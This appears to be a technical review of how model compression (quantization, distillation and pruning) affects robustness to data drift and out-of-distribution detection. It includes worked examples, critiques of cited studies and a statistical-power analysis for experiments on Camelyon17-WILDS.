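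At 2 bits, much of the accuracy lost on corrupted images is what one would expect from a less accurate network. Quantizing ResNet18 to 2 bits lowered its accuracy by 5.1 points on ordinary images and 6.4 points on corrupted ones. The gaps between the full-precision ResNet50 and ResNet18 have a similar ratio, at 5.6 points on ordinary images and 7.6 on corrupted ones.

Xiao and colleagues report that impulse noise was the most harmful corruption for three of the quantized networks. It was also the most harmful at full precision, at least for ResNet18. With Gaussian noise, ResNet18 was only 0.1 points less accurate at 4 bits than at full precision, but the difference was 3.7 points with reduced contrast and 3.6 with pixelation. Pruning caused the largest losses on noise, so a test designed for pruned networks could miss the main weakness of a quantized one.

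In the study of conversion tools, QAT usually kept the converted model's accuracy closer to the original's. For ResNet20, it reduced the average absolute change in accuracy from 0.89 points to 0.05 with 8-bit Core ML, but increased it from 0.20 to 0.77 with 8-bit TensorFlow Lite. A small change is useful only if the original model is robust, and QAT improved ResNet20's accuracy before conversion on only 5 of 20 test sets. *GAQAT* (2024) argues that training for low precision can conflict with training for good generalization to new domains. Methods that look for flat regions of the loss improve this generalization, but researchers developed them for full-precision training.

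### A linear model of the extra loss

Deng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks*, use a simple model to explain why quantized networks might lose more accuracy under drift. The network is a single matrix W with h rows and weights between −a and a. Its output is Wx, and the correct output is Wx plus random noise ξ. The input x has mean zero. Drift adds a random perturbation δ to the input, which also has mean zero and is independent of x. Rounding adds an error ΔW to the weights, and the entries of ΔW are independent of each other and of the input.

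With n bits, neighbouring levels are 2a/(2ⁿ − 1) apart. Each rounding error is equally likely to fall anywhere within half a step of zero, so its variance is the step squared divided by 12:

v = a² / [3(2ⁿ − 1)²].

On a drifted input, the full-precision network's error is ξ − Wδ. The quantized network's error is ξ − Wδ − ΔW(x + δ). All the random terms average to zero and are independent, so the products between them disappear from the average squared error. Quantization therefore adds the average of ‖ΔW(x + δ)‖², which is

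ΔL = h · v · (V_x + V_δ),

where V_x is the total variance of the input and V_δ that of the perturbation. The published formula has an additional factor for the width of the matrix, because the proof wrongly splits the trace of a product into a product of traces. This doesn't change how the loss depends on n.

Going from 8 bits to 4 multiplies the extra loss from quantization by (255/15)², or 289, whereas a perturbation with a quarter of the input's variance increases that loss by 25%.

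The formula supports a weaker claim than Deng and colleagues' conclusion that quantized networks are highly vulnerable to drift. The V_x part of the loss exists without drift, and the V_δ part may be small compared with the harm that drift does to the full-precision network. At 4 bits, the V_δ part is 0.4% of that harm if the weights are independent and spread evenly between −a and a, and about 15% if most weights are close to zero, with a standard deviation of a/10.

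Real networks break most of the assumptions. They have many nonlinear layers, and errors from one layer pass through the next. Fog or a new scanner shifts the average input instead of adding noise with mean zero. Engineers often round activations as well as weights, and with careful methods they choose the rounding to suit calibration data, so the rounding errors are not independent. The formula also predicts squared error, not accuracy.

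Deng and colleagues' own measurements don't follow the formula closely. They tested ViT-B, a vision transformer, on severely corrupted ImageNet images. Its accuracy was 55.5% at full precision, 54.2% at 8 bits, 47.7% at 6, 48.0% at 4 and 27.8% at 3. The formula predicts about 18 times as much extra loss at 4 bits as at 6, yet the 4-bit network was slightly more accurate. The two networks were quantized with different PTQ methods, and the better method used at 4 bits apparently made up for the lower precision.

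Findings for 8-bit and 4-bit networks shouldn't be pooled, because 4-bit rounding steps are 17 times as large and the methods often differ too. "4-bit" can mean rounding only the weights, as in *Recti-Q*, rounding the activations as well, or training at 4 bits. Averaging all of these with 8-bit results would hide the conditions under which quantization does harm.

*Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (Cha, Kwon and Lee, 2026) proposes a different explanation for the extra loss. In its measurements on ViT-B, corruption shrank the top class's lead over the next one by 46% but didn't increase rounding error, so the same error changed more answers. For example, if rounding can move each logit by up to 0.5, it can reduce a lead by up to 1. A lead of 1.8 is then safe, but if it shrinks by 46% to 0.97, rounding can change the answer.

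### Adapting a quantized network during use

Test-time adaptation adjusts a network using the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. Most methods compute gradients by working backwards through the network, which quantized networks generally don't support. Deng and colleagues avoid this with a method called ZOA, which runs each batch through the network twice. The second run uses slightly different values of some parameters θ, mainly those that rescale activations between layers. ZOA compares the two losses to estimate the gradient:

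ĝ = [L(θ + cε) − L(θ)] / (c · ε),

where ε is a random direction, c is the size of the change, and the division by ε is separate for each parameter. With c = 0.02 and ε = 1, a fall in the loss from 2.00 to 1.98 gives an estimate of −1, so ZOA increases that parameter slightly. The loss rewards confident predictions and features whose averages and spreads match those of ordinary images. ZOA also stores up to 32 earlier sets of adjustments and reuses them when similar drift returns.

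Over ten passes through 15 types of image corruption, the adaptation method ZOA raised ViT-B's average accuracy from 54.2% to 61.7% at 8 bits, from 47.7% to 55.8% at 6 bits and from 48.0% to 53.2% at 4 bits. The adapted 8-bit network was more accurate than the unadapted full-precision one. But ZOA also raised the full-precision network's accuracy, from 55.5% to 67.5%, in a separate test with settings for more powerful hardware.

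Cha and colleagues developed a method called QuAR that needs only one run per batch and leaves the network's parameters unchanged. A quantizer's levels are fixed, so if drift narrows the range of an activation, its values fall on fewer levels and lose detail. In the last four blocks of the network, QuAR moves each activation x partway back towards its usual range before rounding:

x̂ = ½x + ½[(x − μ_t) · σ_s/σ_t + μ_s].

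Here μ_s and σ_s are the activation's mean and standard deviation on ordinary data, and μ_t and σ_t are running estimates from the incoming data. Suppose the quantization levels are 0.5 apart and an activation normally ranges from −2 to 2, which covers nine levels. If drift halves the range to between −1 and 1, it covers only five. QuAR stretches the range to between −1.5 and 1.5, which covers seven.

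When Cha and colleagues reset the methods after each corruption, QuAR reached 54.4% accuracy at 6 bits and ZOA reached 51.4%. In a continuous stream of ten passes, QuAR averaged 53.9% and ZOA 52.7%. Deng and colleagues report 55.8% for ZOA, which is higher than both averages, so the ranking may depend on the test setup. Cha and colleagues also applied their correction at full precision, which the *Recti-Q* experiments did not. QuAR gained 3.8 points at full precision and more than 6 at every quantized setting, so part of its benefit seems to come from undoing harm specific to quantization.

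## Does a distilled student inherit its teacher's detection and robustness?

A distilled student often flags unfamiliar inputs about as well as its teacher, but most of the evidence comes from students the same size as their teachers. Students usually keep less of their teacher's robustness to data drift, and changing the training data has often improved robustness more than having a teacher did.

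### What distillation leaves open

Distillation trains the student to match the teacher only on the training inputs. If these are all photographs of animals, the student can match the teacher on all of them and still respond differently to an image of a street number.

Medina, Honeine and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement in *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026). They distilled four large image classifiers into a MobileNet with about 2.6 million weights, using blends of two CIFAR-100 photographs as training images. They compared the teacher's and student's probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. The divergence was between 0.04 and 0.07 on real photographs and between 0.22 and 0.82 on blends.

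The student had trained on blends of two inputs, so training on a type of input doesn't guarantee that a student will match its teacher on it either. Medina and colleagues think the student learned something of its own, because its response to a blend was closer to a mixture of its responses to the two originals than the teacher's was. But the student may also have been too small to copy the teacher on blends.

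A student can match its teacher's probabilities exactly even if its logits for an input are all higher or lower than the teacher's by the same amount. Such a shift doesn't change the standard distillation loss. If the shift varies from input to input, the energy score can rank inputs differently in the two networks even though the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the same.

### Students that follow their teachers

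Lee and Cheon (2020), in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, trained classifiers on street numbers, CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, then used each as the teacher of a new network with the same architecture. The students were trained only on in-distribution images and the teacher's probabilities for them. Their AUROC for out-of-distribution detection was close to the teacher's on every out-of-distribution dataset.

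The researchers then improved some of the teachers with outlier exposure, which fine-tunes a network to give every class the same probability on unfamiliar images. The students still trained only on familiar images, yet they improved on the same unfamiliar datasets as their teachers. The teachers' probabilities for familiar images evidently carried some of what the teachers had learned from the unfamiliar ones.

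One experiment also used a student with a different architecture from its teacher's, a DenseNet with 1.1 million weights, half as many as the teacher had. The teacher was trained on outliers from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs.

| AUROC on unfamiliar images | Teacher | Student, same architecture | Student, half the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 84.3% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing | 95.2% | 96.0% | 96.6% |
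| Street numbers | 94.2% | 94.5% | 94.2% |
| Scenes | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

This is encouraging for compression, but it covers only one small student. There was also no DenseNet trained without a teacher for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the student's performance came from the teacher. Inheritance alone can't explain the result on handwritten digits, where the DenseNet beat its teacher by 9 points.

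Softening the targets isn't enough to improve detection. Label smoothing mixes the true label with an equal probability for every class, which is like learning from a teacher completely unsure about every image. Lee and Cheon found that it always made detection worse, even at settings that improved both accuracy and calibration. The useful information seems to be in how the teacher divides probability among the wrong classes.

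A student can also inherit its teacher's overconfidence or underconfidence. In Medina and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, one teacher's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 6 points, and its student's did by 5. Another teacher was underconfident by 3 points, and its student by nearly 4.

### Scores that use outputs and scores that use features

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, compared ordinary and distilled versions of five ImageNet classifiers. They argue that a detector should accept any input the classifier labels correctly, even a drifted one, and reject any input it gets wrong. Their error rate is

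DER = (correctly classified inputs rejected + all other inputs accepted) / all inputs,

with the threshold set to accept 99% of correctly classified training images. They averaged it over eight test sets, four of which contained new classes. The other four contained familiar classes, including corrupted photographs and artistic renditions. The measure therefore mixes detection with robustness, and a more accurate classifier has fewer mistakes to catch.

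Detection with MSP was better on the distilled version of all five classifiers. Nearest-neighbour detection improved by 26.95% with a distilled ResNet-50 and worsened by 8.96% with a distilled DeiT-B, a vision transformer. These figures seem to be percentage points, as elsewhere in the study. Nearest neighbours had an error rate of 69.2% on the ordinary ResNet-50, so a fall of 27 points would leave it at about 42%, still worse than the 31.6% that MSP achieved without distillation.

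The opposite signs are unsurprising if distillation matched only the outputs, because very different features can produce the same outputs. Suppose a network has two features and its last layer gives zero weight to the second. A training image has features (3, 0) and an unfamiliar image has (3, 4), so both get the same logits. After scaling to length one, the feature vectors are 0.89 apart, and a nearest-neighbour detector can flag the unfamiliar image. If a student loses the second feature, both images have features (3, 0). Its logits can still match the teacher's, but the distance is now zero and the detector accepts the unfamiliar image. Another student might gain a useful feature, also without changing its logits.

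MSP should therefore survive distillation more reliably than a score based on features. Using outputs doesn't guarantee that a score will survive, though, since Zhu and colleagues found inconsistent effects across models for the scores other than MSP, including energy.

The study compared networks with the same architecture, trained with and without distillation. It therefore shows how distillation affects a network of a given size, but not how much of a larger teacher's detection ability a smaller student keeps.

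### Distilling the ranking of unlikely classes

If the teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes help detection, training the student to copy them more carefully might help further. *Mining the Shadows* (Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a loss that does this. For a familiar photograph of a dog, a network should give related classes such as wolf a higher probability than unrelated ones, but it may not do so for an unfamiliar image that looks like a dog.

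Ordinary distillation gives little weight to this ranking when the teacher is confident. The new method first trains a teacher in the usual way and softens its probabilities with a temperature. For each training image, it then draws a ranking of the classes by choosing one at random according to the teacher's probabilities, removing it, and choosing again from the rest. After each removal, it rescales the remaining probabilities in both networks so that they add up to 1:

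p_y(remaining) = p_y / (1 − sum of the probabilities removed).

At each position in the ranking, it applies the ordinary distillation loss to the remaining classes. It then sums these losses and combines the total with the usual loss on the true label.

Suppose the teacher gives a photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.97 for cat, 0.02 for lynx, 0.009 for fox and 0.001 for truck, and a student gives the same values but swaps lynx and truck. The Kullback–Leibler divergence over all four classes is only 0.057. With cat removed and the rest rescaled to sum to 1, the probabilities for lynx, fox and truck are 0.67, 0.30 and 0.03 for the teacher and 0.03, 0.30 and 0.67 for the student. The divergence rises to 1.90, so training to minimize it pushes the student strongly to correct the order.

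The teacher and student in this test were both ResNet-18s, so this was self-distillation and didn't make the network smaller. The table shows FPR95 (lower is better) for LogitGap, a score equal to the highest logit minus the average of the others. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | Ordinary self-distillation | Ranking distillation |
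|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 61.3% | 31.3% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 41.7% | 20.0% | 19.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 54.7% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 55.2% | 53.8% | 53.0% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 54.8% | 54.2% | 51.6% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 32.9% | 28.7% | 29.1% |

Ranking distillation roughly halved FPR95 on CIFAR-10, but standard self-distillation achieved nearly all of that reduction. Part of the reduction may also come from differences in training, because the ordinary networks were ready-made public ones, while the researchers tuned their own method on validation sets that included unfamiliar images. The ranking itself improved results by 0.8 to 2.6 points in five of the six comparisons and made the sixth slightly worse. Accuracy fell from 95.1% to 94.7% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 86.4% to 87.5% on ImageNet-200.

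Denipitiyage and colleagues also analysed a simplified linear classifier. They assumed that unfamiliar inputs share some features with one familiar class but lack the features that related classes have in common. Under this assumption, the average ranking of the unlikely classes reverses for unfamiliar inputs, and self-distillation makes this reversal easier to detect. But to a first approximation, self-distillation doesn't change how well the gap between the top logit and another logit separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. LogitGap is an average of such gaps, so the theory doesn't directly explain the improvement in the table.

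### Robust teachers and image augmentation

In an early test of robustness to drift, the workshop paper *Towards improving robustness of compressed CNNs* (Hoffmann, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2021) distilled several versions of ResNet50 into a ResNet18, using 100 of ImageNet's classes. A robust teacher raised the student's accuracy on corrupted images by up to 12 points, even when the student trained only on clean images. Higher accuracy on clean images doesn't explain the gain, because the students of the most helpful teacher were no more accurate on them than the other students.

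That teacher had trained with AugMix and DeepAugment augmentation. DeepAugment distorts images by passing them through randomly altered image-processing networks. When the student used the same augmentation, distillation added less.

| Accuracy | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | Artistic renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ordinary training | 88.1% | 49.3% | 31.1% |
| ResNet18 with augmentation | 87.0% | 72.0% | 46.4% |
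| ResNet18 with augmentation and distillation | 89.4% | 74.0% | 50.0% |
| ResNet50 with augmentation, pruned to the same size | 92.7% | 79.2% | 55.0% |
| ResNet50 with augmentation (the teacher) | 93.8% | 79.4% | 59.1% |

Augmentation raised the student's accuracy on corrupted images by 22.7 points, and distillation raised it by another 2. The student was still 5.4 points behind its teacher on corrupted images and 9.1 behind on artistic renditions. It was also 4.4 points behind on ordinary images, so being a weaker classifier overall may explain much of its gap on corrupted images.

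The pruned ResNet50 kept almost all of the teacher's accuracy on corrupted images. On Office-31, by contrast, distilled networks beat pruned ones, but the researchers in that study removed whole filters. Hoffmann and colleagues removed individual weights, which harmed robustness less than removing filters did in their tests.

A student's gains also depend on the type of drift. Medina and colleagues tested their small MobileNet on severely corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs. Training it with the strongest teacher instead of no teacher raised accuracy from 26.9% to 65.9% with reduced contrast and from 46.9% to 64.9% in fog. With Gaussian noise, accuracy rose only from 6.1% to 9.3%, and with pixelation it fell from 19.5% to 18.1%. The researchers suggest that training on blended photographs prepares a student for smooth changes but not for the loss of fine detail.

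### Compressed BERT models and shortcuts

Language models can do well on an ordinary test by using shortcuts, such as judging that one sentence follows from another because the two share many words. Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, tested compressed versions of BERT-base on data where such shortcuts fail. They used three tasks, which were judging whether one sentence follows from another, checking facts, and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. For each task, the table gives accuracy on ordinary data and then on one shifted test set.

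| Model | Weights | Sentence pairs | Fact checking | Question pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 109 million | 84.2% / 59.8% | 86.2% / 58.9% | 90.9% / 48.9% |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 82.3% / 51.2% | 84.5% / 51.9% | 89.9% / 48.1% |
| MiniLM, also distilled | 66 million | 83.1% / 51.4% | 84.2% / 53.4% | 89.9% / 46.8% |
| First six layers of BERT-base | 66 million | 80.8% / 51.6% | 84.4% / 52.6% | 90.0% / 46.0% |
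| Six-layer model pretrained from scratch | 66 million | 81.6% / 52.2% | 85.8% / 54.7% | 90.0% / 46.4% |
| BERT-base pruned by 40% | 65 million | 84.0% / 54.7% | 86.4% / 57.2% | 90.5% / 46.6% |

The distilled models scored within about 2 points of BERT-base on ordinary data. On HANS, a set of shifted sentence pairs, they scored more than 8 points below BERT-base and were close to chance. DistilBERT was an exception on the question task, where it trailed BERT-base by about the same small margin on shifted data as on ordinary data.

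Du and colleagues measured the loss of robustness by dividing each model's relative drop in performance from ordinary to shifted data by BERT-base's drop. Averaged over the tasks, this ratio was 1.16 for both distilled models. The two undistilled six-layer models had similar ratios, 1.16 for the truncated one and 1.13 for the one pretrained from scratch. Distillation therefore did little extra harm, but it did not pass on the teacher's robustness. Du and colleagues conclude that the compression process plays a significant role in the loss, but the results for the undistilled models suggest that size matters more.

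These students had imitated a teacher only during general pretraining. When Du and colleagues also distilled MiniLM on the sentence task, its accuracy on HANS rose from 51.4% to 53.7%. They then made the teacher's answers less confident on easy examples, which are more likely to contain shortcuts. They counted an example as easy if its loss varied little between five copies of BERT pruned to different degrees.

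The method raises each teacher probability to a power d, which is 1 for the hardest examples and smaller for easy ones, then rescales the results to sum to 1. With d = 0.5, probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 become 0.76, 0.16 and 0.08. The method raised MiniLM's accuracy on HANS to 57.8%, recovering about three-quarters of what it had lost relative to BERT-base. Its accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs also rose slightly, from 83.1% to 83.7%.

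### Giving more weight to consistent answers

*Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (Kannangara and Dutta, September 2026) proposed another way to stop students from copying a teacher's shortcuts. A separate language model writes five paraphrases of each training example without changing the right answer. If the teacher's answer changes with the wording, the teacher is probably relying on something superficial, and the student should give its answer less weight.

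For each example i, the method calculates D_i, the average distance between the teacher's predictions for every pair of wordings. The weight is

w_i = exp(−D_i/τ),

where a smaller τ penalizes inconsistency more. The method then rescales the weights to average 1 within each training batch, which gives w̃_i. The loss is

L = (1 − λ) · (loss on the true labels) + λ · Σ w̃_i · KL(teacher, student).

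For example, suppose the teacher scores two positive film reviews, each in two wordings, and the distance D is the difference in probability between the wordings. The teacher gives the first review a 0.9 probability of being positive in both wordings, so D is 0. It gives the second review 0.8 in one wording and 0.2 in the other, so D is 0.6. With τ = 1, the weights are 1 and 0.55, which become 1.29 and 0.71 after rescaling.

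For the review whose wording misleads the teacher, with λ = 0.5 and no weighting, the true label of 1 and the teacher's output of 0.2 count equally, so the loss is lowest when the student outputs 0.60. With the weight of 0.71, the best output is (1 + 0.71 × 0.2)/(1 + 0.71), or 0.67. With τ = 0.1, the teacher's influence on this review almost disappears and the best output is nearly 1. For the first review, the best output hardly changes at τ = 1, from 0.95 to 0.94.

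The method can't detect a teacher that is consistently wrong. If the teacher gave the second review 0.2 in both wordings, D would be 0 and the review would get full weight. Kannangara and Dutta prove that weighting reduces the influence of shortcuts on training, but their proof assumes that shortcut effects average out across wordings, which excludes this case.

The two students tested were a DeBERTa with 71 million weights and a Qwen2.5 with half a billion. SQuAD-v2 and Natural Questions contain questions about text passages, and the table gives their scores as F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. Scores for sentence pairs are accuracy.

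| Student and test | Standard distillation | With paraphrases | With paraphrases and weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, ordinary sentence pairs | 82.0% | 85.3% | 84.7% |
| DeBERTa, HANS | 52.3% | 61.0% | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5, HANS | 51.7% | 52.8% | 55.0% |
| DeBERTa, SQuAD-v2 (familiar) | 70.6% | 51.5% | 51.4% |
| DeBERTa, Natural Questions (shifted) | 28.2% | 51.9% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5, SQuAD-v2 (familiar) | 75.5% | 48.0% | 48.8% |
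| Qwen2.5, Natural Questions (shifted) | 40.9% | 57.1% | 57.3% |

The full method had the best score on 15 of 16 shifted tests across four tasks. Compared with standard distillation, it gained an average of 4.3 points on shifted sentence pairs and 14.9 on shifted questions. Most of the gain came from the paraphrases. Weighting added 1.7 of the 4.3 points and only 0.5 of the 14.9, probably because the weights were nearly equal. In separate tests on questions, using a τ of 0.1 instead of 1 raised scores by up to 9.8 points.

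Increasing the number of training examples from 5,000 to 50,000 also raised the DeBERTa student's accuracy on HANS from 52.0% to 68.2%, a larger gain than weighting gave in any of the main tests.

The gains on shifted questions came with losses of 19 and 27 points on familiar ones. Kannangara and Dutta suggest that the paraphrases moved the training data away from the original distribution. Alternatively, the students may have become less likely to leave a question unanswered. Many questions in SQuAD-v2 have no answer in the passage, so a student that always gave an answer would score lower there and higher on any test where most questions can be answered.

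## What can Camelyon17-WILDS show about compressed models?

Camelyon17-WILDS can show whether compression makes a tumour classifier less accurate at a new hospital, but only if the experiment separates that effect from random variation between training runs. Retraining the same network with a different random seed typically changes its accuracy at the new hospital by several percentage points, which is more than 8-bit quantization usually does. The dataset is less suitable for testing out-of-distribution detection, because the new hospital's patches belong to the same two classes as the training data and it isn't obvious that a detector should flag them.

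### The dataset and its baseline

The images come from 50 microscope slides of lymph nodes from patients with breast cancer, with ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. Pathologists outlined the tumours by hand. Koh and colleagues cut the slides into patches of 96 by 96 pixels and labelled a patch as tumour if its central 32 by 32 pixels contained any tumour tissue. Half the patches in each set are labelled as tumour, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

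| Set | Hospitals | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Three | 30 | 302,436 |
| Validation, familiar | The same three | The same 30 | 33,560 |
| Validation, new | A fourth | 10 | 34,904 |
| Test, new | A fifth | 10 | 85,054 |

Camelyon17-WILDS uses the fifth hospital as the test set because that hospital's patches looked the most distinctive. Earlier work on the same kind of slides suggests that most of the variation between hospitals comes from staining. The familiar validation patches come from slides the network also trained on, so accuracy on them probably overstates how well the network would do on a new patient at the same hospital.

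Koh and colleagues trained the baseline, a convolutional network called DenseNet-121, from scratch with ten random seeds. Average accuracy was 93.2% at the familiar hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth and 70.3% at the fifth. They kept the version of each network that did best at the fourth hospital, which explains part of the gap between the last two figures.

Most of the drop in accuracy at the fifth hospital seems to come from the change of hospital rather than from its slides being harder to read. When the researchers moved one of the hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Three training methods designed for such changes did no better than ordinary training, with accuracies between 59.5% and 68.4%.

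A more recent DenseNet-121 had the same weakness. Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* to estimate what share of patches contain tumour. Its accuracy was 96.6% on familiar data, but 78.7% and 67.3% at two held-out hospitals. Half the patches there contained tumour, but its average prediction was 0.339, so it leaned towards calling tissue healthy.

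This lean could make a compressed model look more robust than it is. Suppose the new stain lowers the tumour logit by 1 in every patch, so the network misses many tumours. If compression raises the tumour logit by 0.5 in every patch, the network recognizes more of them and its accuracy probably rises. But the compressed network is no better at telling tumour from healthy tissue, and an engineer could have got the same gain by moving the dense model's decision threshold. Reporting the AUROC for tumour against healthy patches alongside accuracy would reveal this, because a uniform shift doesn't change the AUROC.

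### Why equally accurate models differ so much

Miller and colleagues found that models with about 95% ordinary accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% accuracy at the new hospital. The range stayed wide when they averaged each model over ten training runs, so it reflects the models' design as well as chance differences between training runs.

The random seed alone has a large effect on accuracy. In ten runs by Koh and colleagues that differed only in the seed, accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points at the fifth hospital and 3.1 at the fourth. They conclude that some networks do well at both familiar and new hospitals, but that nobody can reliably identify them using only the training and validation data. They therefore ask researchers to submit results from ten seeds on this dataset, instead of the three they require on most others.

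This spread is larger than the sampling error of about 0.16 points that we would expect if the network's errors on the 85,054 test patches were independent. But the patches come from ten slides, and patches from one slide share its stain and much of its tissue structure, so the errors are probably correlated. The slide that Koh and colleagues moved into training held about 6% of the test patches. If a network went from classifying every patch on a slide of that size correctly to guessing, that slide alone would lower its test accuracy by about 3 points.

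Miller and colleagues tested this explanation on CIFAR-10. They made several similar versions of each of a small number of images, which gave a large dataset with little variety. Doing this to the test set increased the variation in accuracy under shift much more than doing it to the training set. On the tumour task, strong data augmentation narrowed the range of results at the new hospital but didn't eliminate it. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't make accuracy at the new hospital any easier to predict from in-distribution accuracy.

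### How large an effect could ten runs reveal?

An obvious experiment would train ten dense networks and ten compressed ones with different seeds, then compare their average accuracy at the fifth hospital. If both groups have the standard deviation s = 6.4 that Koh and colleagues found, the standard error of the difference between two groups of n networks is

s · √(2/n) = 6.4 · √(2/10) = 2.9 points.

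With twenty networks in total, an observed difference in accuracy would have to be at least 6.0 points to be significant in a t-test at the 5% level. The test would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect if compression changed accuracy by about 8.5 points.

Many of the losses in other studies are much smaller. In experiments by Shen and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues, networks quantized to 8 bits lost only about a point on drifted data, and even the 4-bit vision transformer in *Recti-Q* lost only 5.6 points on its worst corruption. An experiment with ten networks in each group would probably miss all of these losses. Detecting a 2-point loss would take about 160 dense and 160 compressed networks.

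A better design compresses each dense network and compares it with its own compressed copy. A seed that produces a poor dense network will usually produce a poor compressed one too, and this shared luck cancels out in the difference. If r is the correlation between the accuracy of the dense networks and that of their copies, the standard deviation of the differences is

s_d = s · √(2(1 − r)).

With ten pairs, the smallest effect that a test has an 80% chance of finding is almost the same as s_d.

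| Design, ten networks of each kind | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Separate groups | 8.5 points |
| Pairs, r = 0 | 9.0 points |
| Pairs, r = 0.5 | 6.4 points |
| Pairs, r = 0.9 | 2.9 points |
| Pairs, r = 0.99 | 0.9 points |

If the scores of the original models and their compressed copies have a correlation of 0.9, about 18 pairs would be enough to detect a 2-point loss. Pairing does not reduce the number of models needed if the scores are uncorrelated.

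The correlation probably depends on the compression method. Rounding weights to 8 bits leaves most predictions unchanged, so r should be close to 1. Many rounds of pruning and retraining can change the network more, and a distilled student that starts from random weights may share little of the chance variation in its teacher's performance. Liebenwein and colleagues found that pruned networks agreed with their parents on noisy images more often than separately trained networks did, which is encouraging for pruning. A researcher could estimate r from a few pairs before deciding how many to train.

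Even with pairing, a precise result might not hold at another hospital, because every pair is tested on the same ten slides. Repeating the experiment with each of the five hospitals held out in turn would help, although this would no longer be the standard benchmark. The average effect can also mislead. Compression can't lower accuracy much if the dense network starts at 55%, only 5 points above guessing, but it could lower it by 30 points if the network starts at 85%. Reporting each pair's results would be better than reporting only their average.

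The most informative test would compare dense networks with their own pruned, quantized or low-rank copies, measuring accuracy at the fifth hospital and out-of-distribution detection with the same detection score for both. Koh and colleagues, Miller and colleagues, and Vadlamani and colleagues didn't test compression. Two other papers from 2026 come closer, but neither makes this comparison. One suppresses parts of a network trained on this dataset without making it smaller, and the other compresses a pathology model but tests it on different slides.

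### Can a network drop staining and keep the tumour?

Pruning could improve accuracy at a new hospital if some parts of a network responded mainly to staining. Pei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization*, start from a similar idea. A channel is one of the many filtered versions of the image that a convolutional layer produces. They add a small module that turns each channel up or down:

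m = σ(W₂ · ReLU(BN(W₁z))), and then ẑ = z ⊙ m.

Here z lists the average activation of each channel, and W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices. BN rescales the values, ReLU sets negative ones to zero, and σ maps each result to a gate value between 0 and 1. The last step multiplies each channel by its gate. A penalty on the average gate value pushes as many gates as possible toward zero.

Another penalty grows with how much information the gated features contain about a patch's hospital, and a reward grows with how much they contain about its class. The method also simulates changes in style by giving one image's features the average and standard deviation of another's. If a channel has an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in one patch, and 0.3 and 0.1 in another, a value of 1.0 in the first becomes 0.4. The network learns to produce similar features for both versions.

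Pei and colleagues used the resulting network as the starting point for four existing training methods and compared it with an ordinarily trained DenseNet-121. The table gives accuracy on Camelyon17-WILDS over five runs, with the spread after the ± sign.

| Final training method | From ordinary training | From gated training |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | 75.7% ± 7.4 | 84.3% ± 2.6 |
| IRMX | 73.5% ± 9.3 | 85.9% ± 1.7 |
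| GroupDRO | 76.1% ± 6.5 | 86.2% ± 3.0 |
| VREx | 71.6% ± 7.9 | 86.6% ± 2.7 |

If the spreads are standard deviations, three of the four gains are unlikely to be due to chance, even with only five runs. The exception is the 8.6-point gain with IRM. A hospital will install only one network, so the smaller spread between runs may be as useful to it as the gains.

However, this is poor evidence that removing channels improves robustness. The paper doesn't test the gates without the other penalties and the artificial style changes, any of which could account for the gain. It also doesn't report accuracy for the familiar hospitals. Finally, the method doesn't compress the network, because the gates never reach exactly zero and the module recalculates them for each patch, so a channel that is nearly closed for one may be open for the next.

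The ordinary results also show the risk of comparing a compressed model in one paper with a dense model in another. With the same type of network, Koh and colleagues reported 64.2% for IRM and 68.4% for GroupDRO, 11.5 and 7.7 points below the figures in the table.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that staining has its own channels. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) analyses a network with one hidden layer whose inputs contain core features, which depend on the class, and background features, which vary independently of it. In the tumour task, cell structure might be a core feature and staining a background one. The paper proves that a network with ReLU units learns the background features even though they don't help to predict the class.

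This happens because each unit comes to respond mostly to one class. Suppose a unit is active for 90% of tumour patches and 10% of healthy ones, and the stain has an average strength of 0.5 in both. Tumour patches push the unit's weight on the stain up, and healthy patches push it down, but only when the unit is active. With equal numbers of each, the net push is proportional to

½ · 0.9 · 0.5 − ½ · 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.2.

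In a linear network, every unit is always active, so the two pushes cancel and the weight on the stain doesn't grow.

The stain signal does no harm until the staining changes. If the unit adds a tumour signal of 0.8 to a stain signal of 0.5, its output is 1.3. At a hospital where the stain signal is −0.9, the sum is −0.1, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the tumour signal is lost. Zhang and colleagues call this feature contamination, and it can happen even if staining isn't linked to tumours in the training data.

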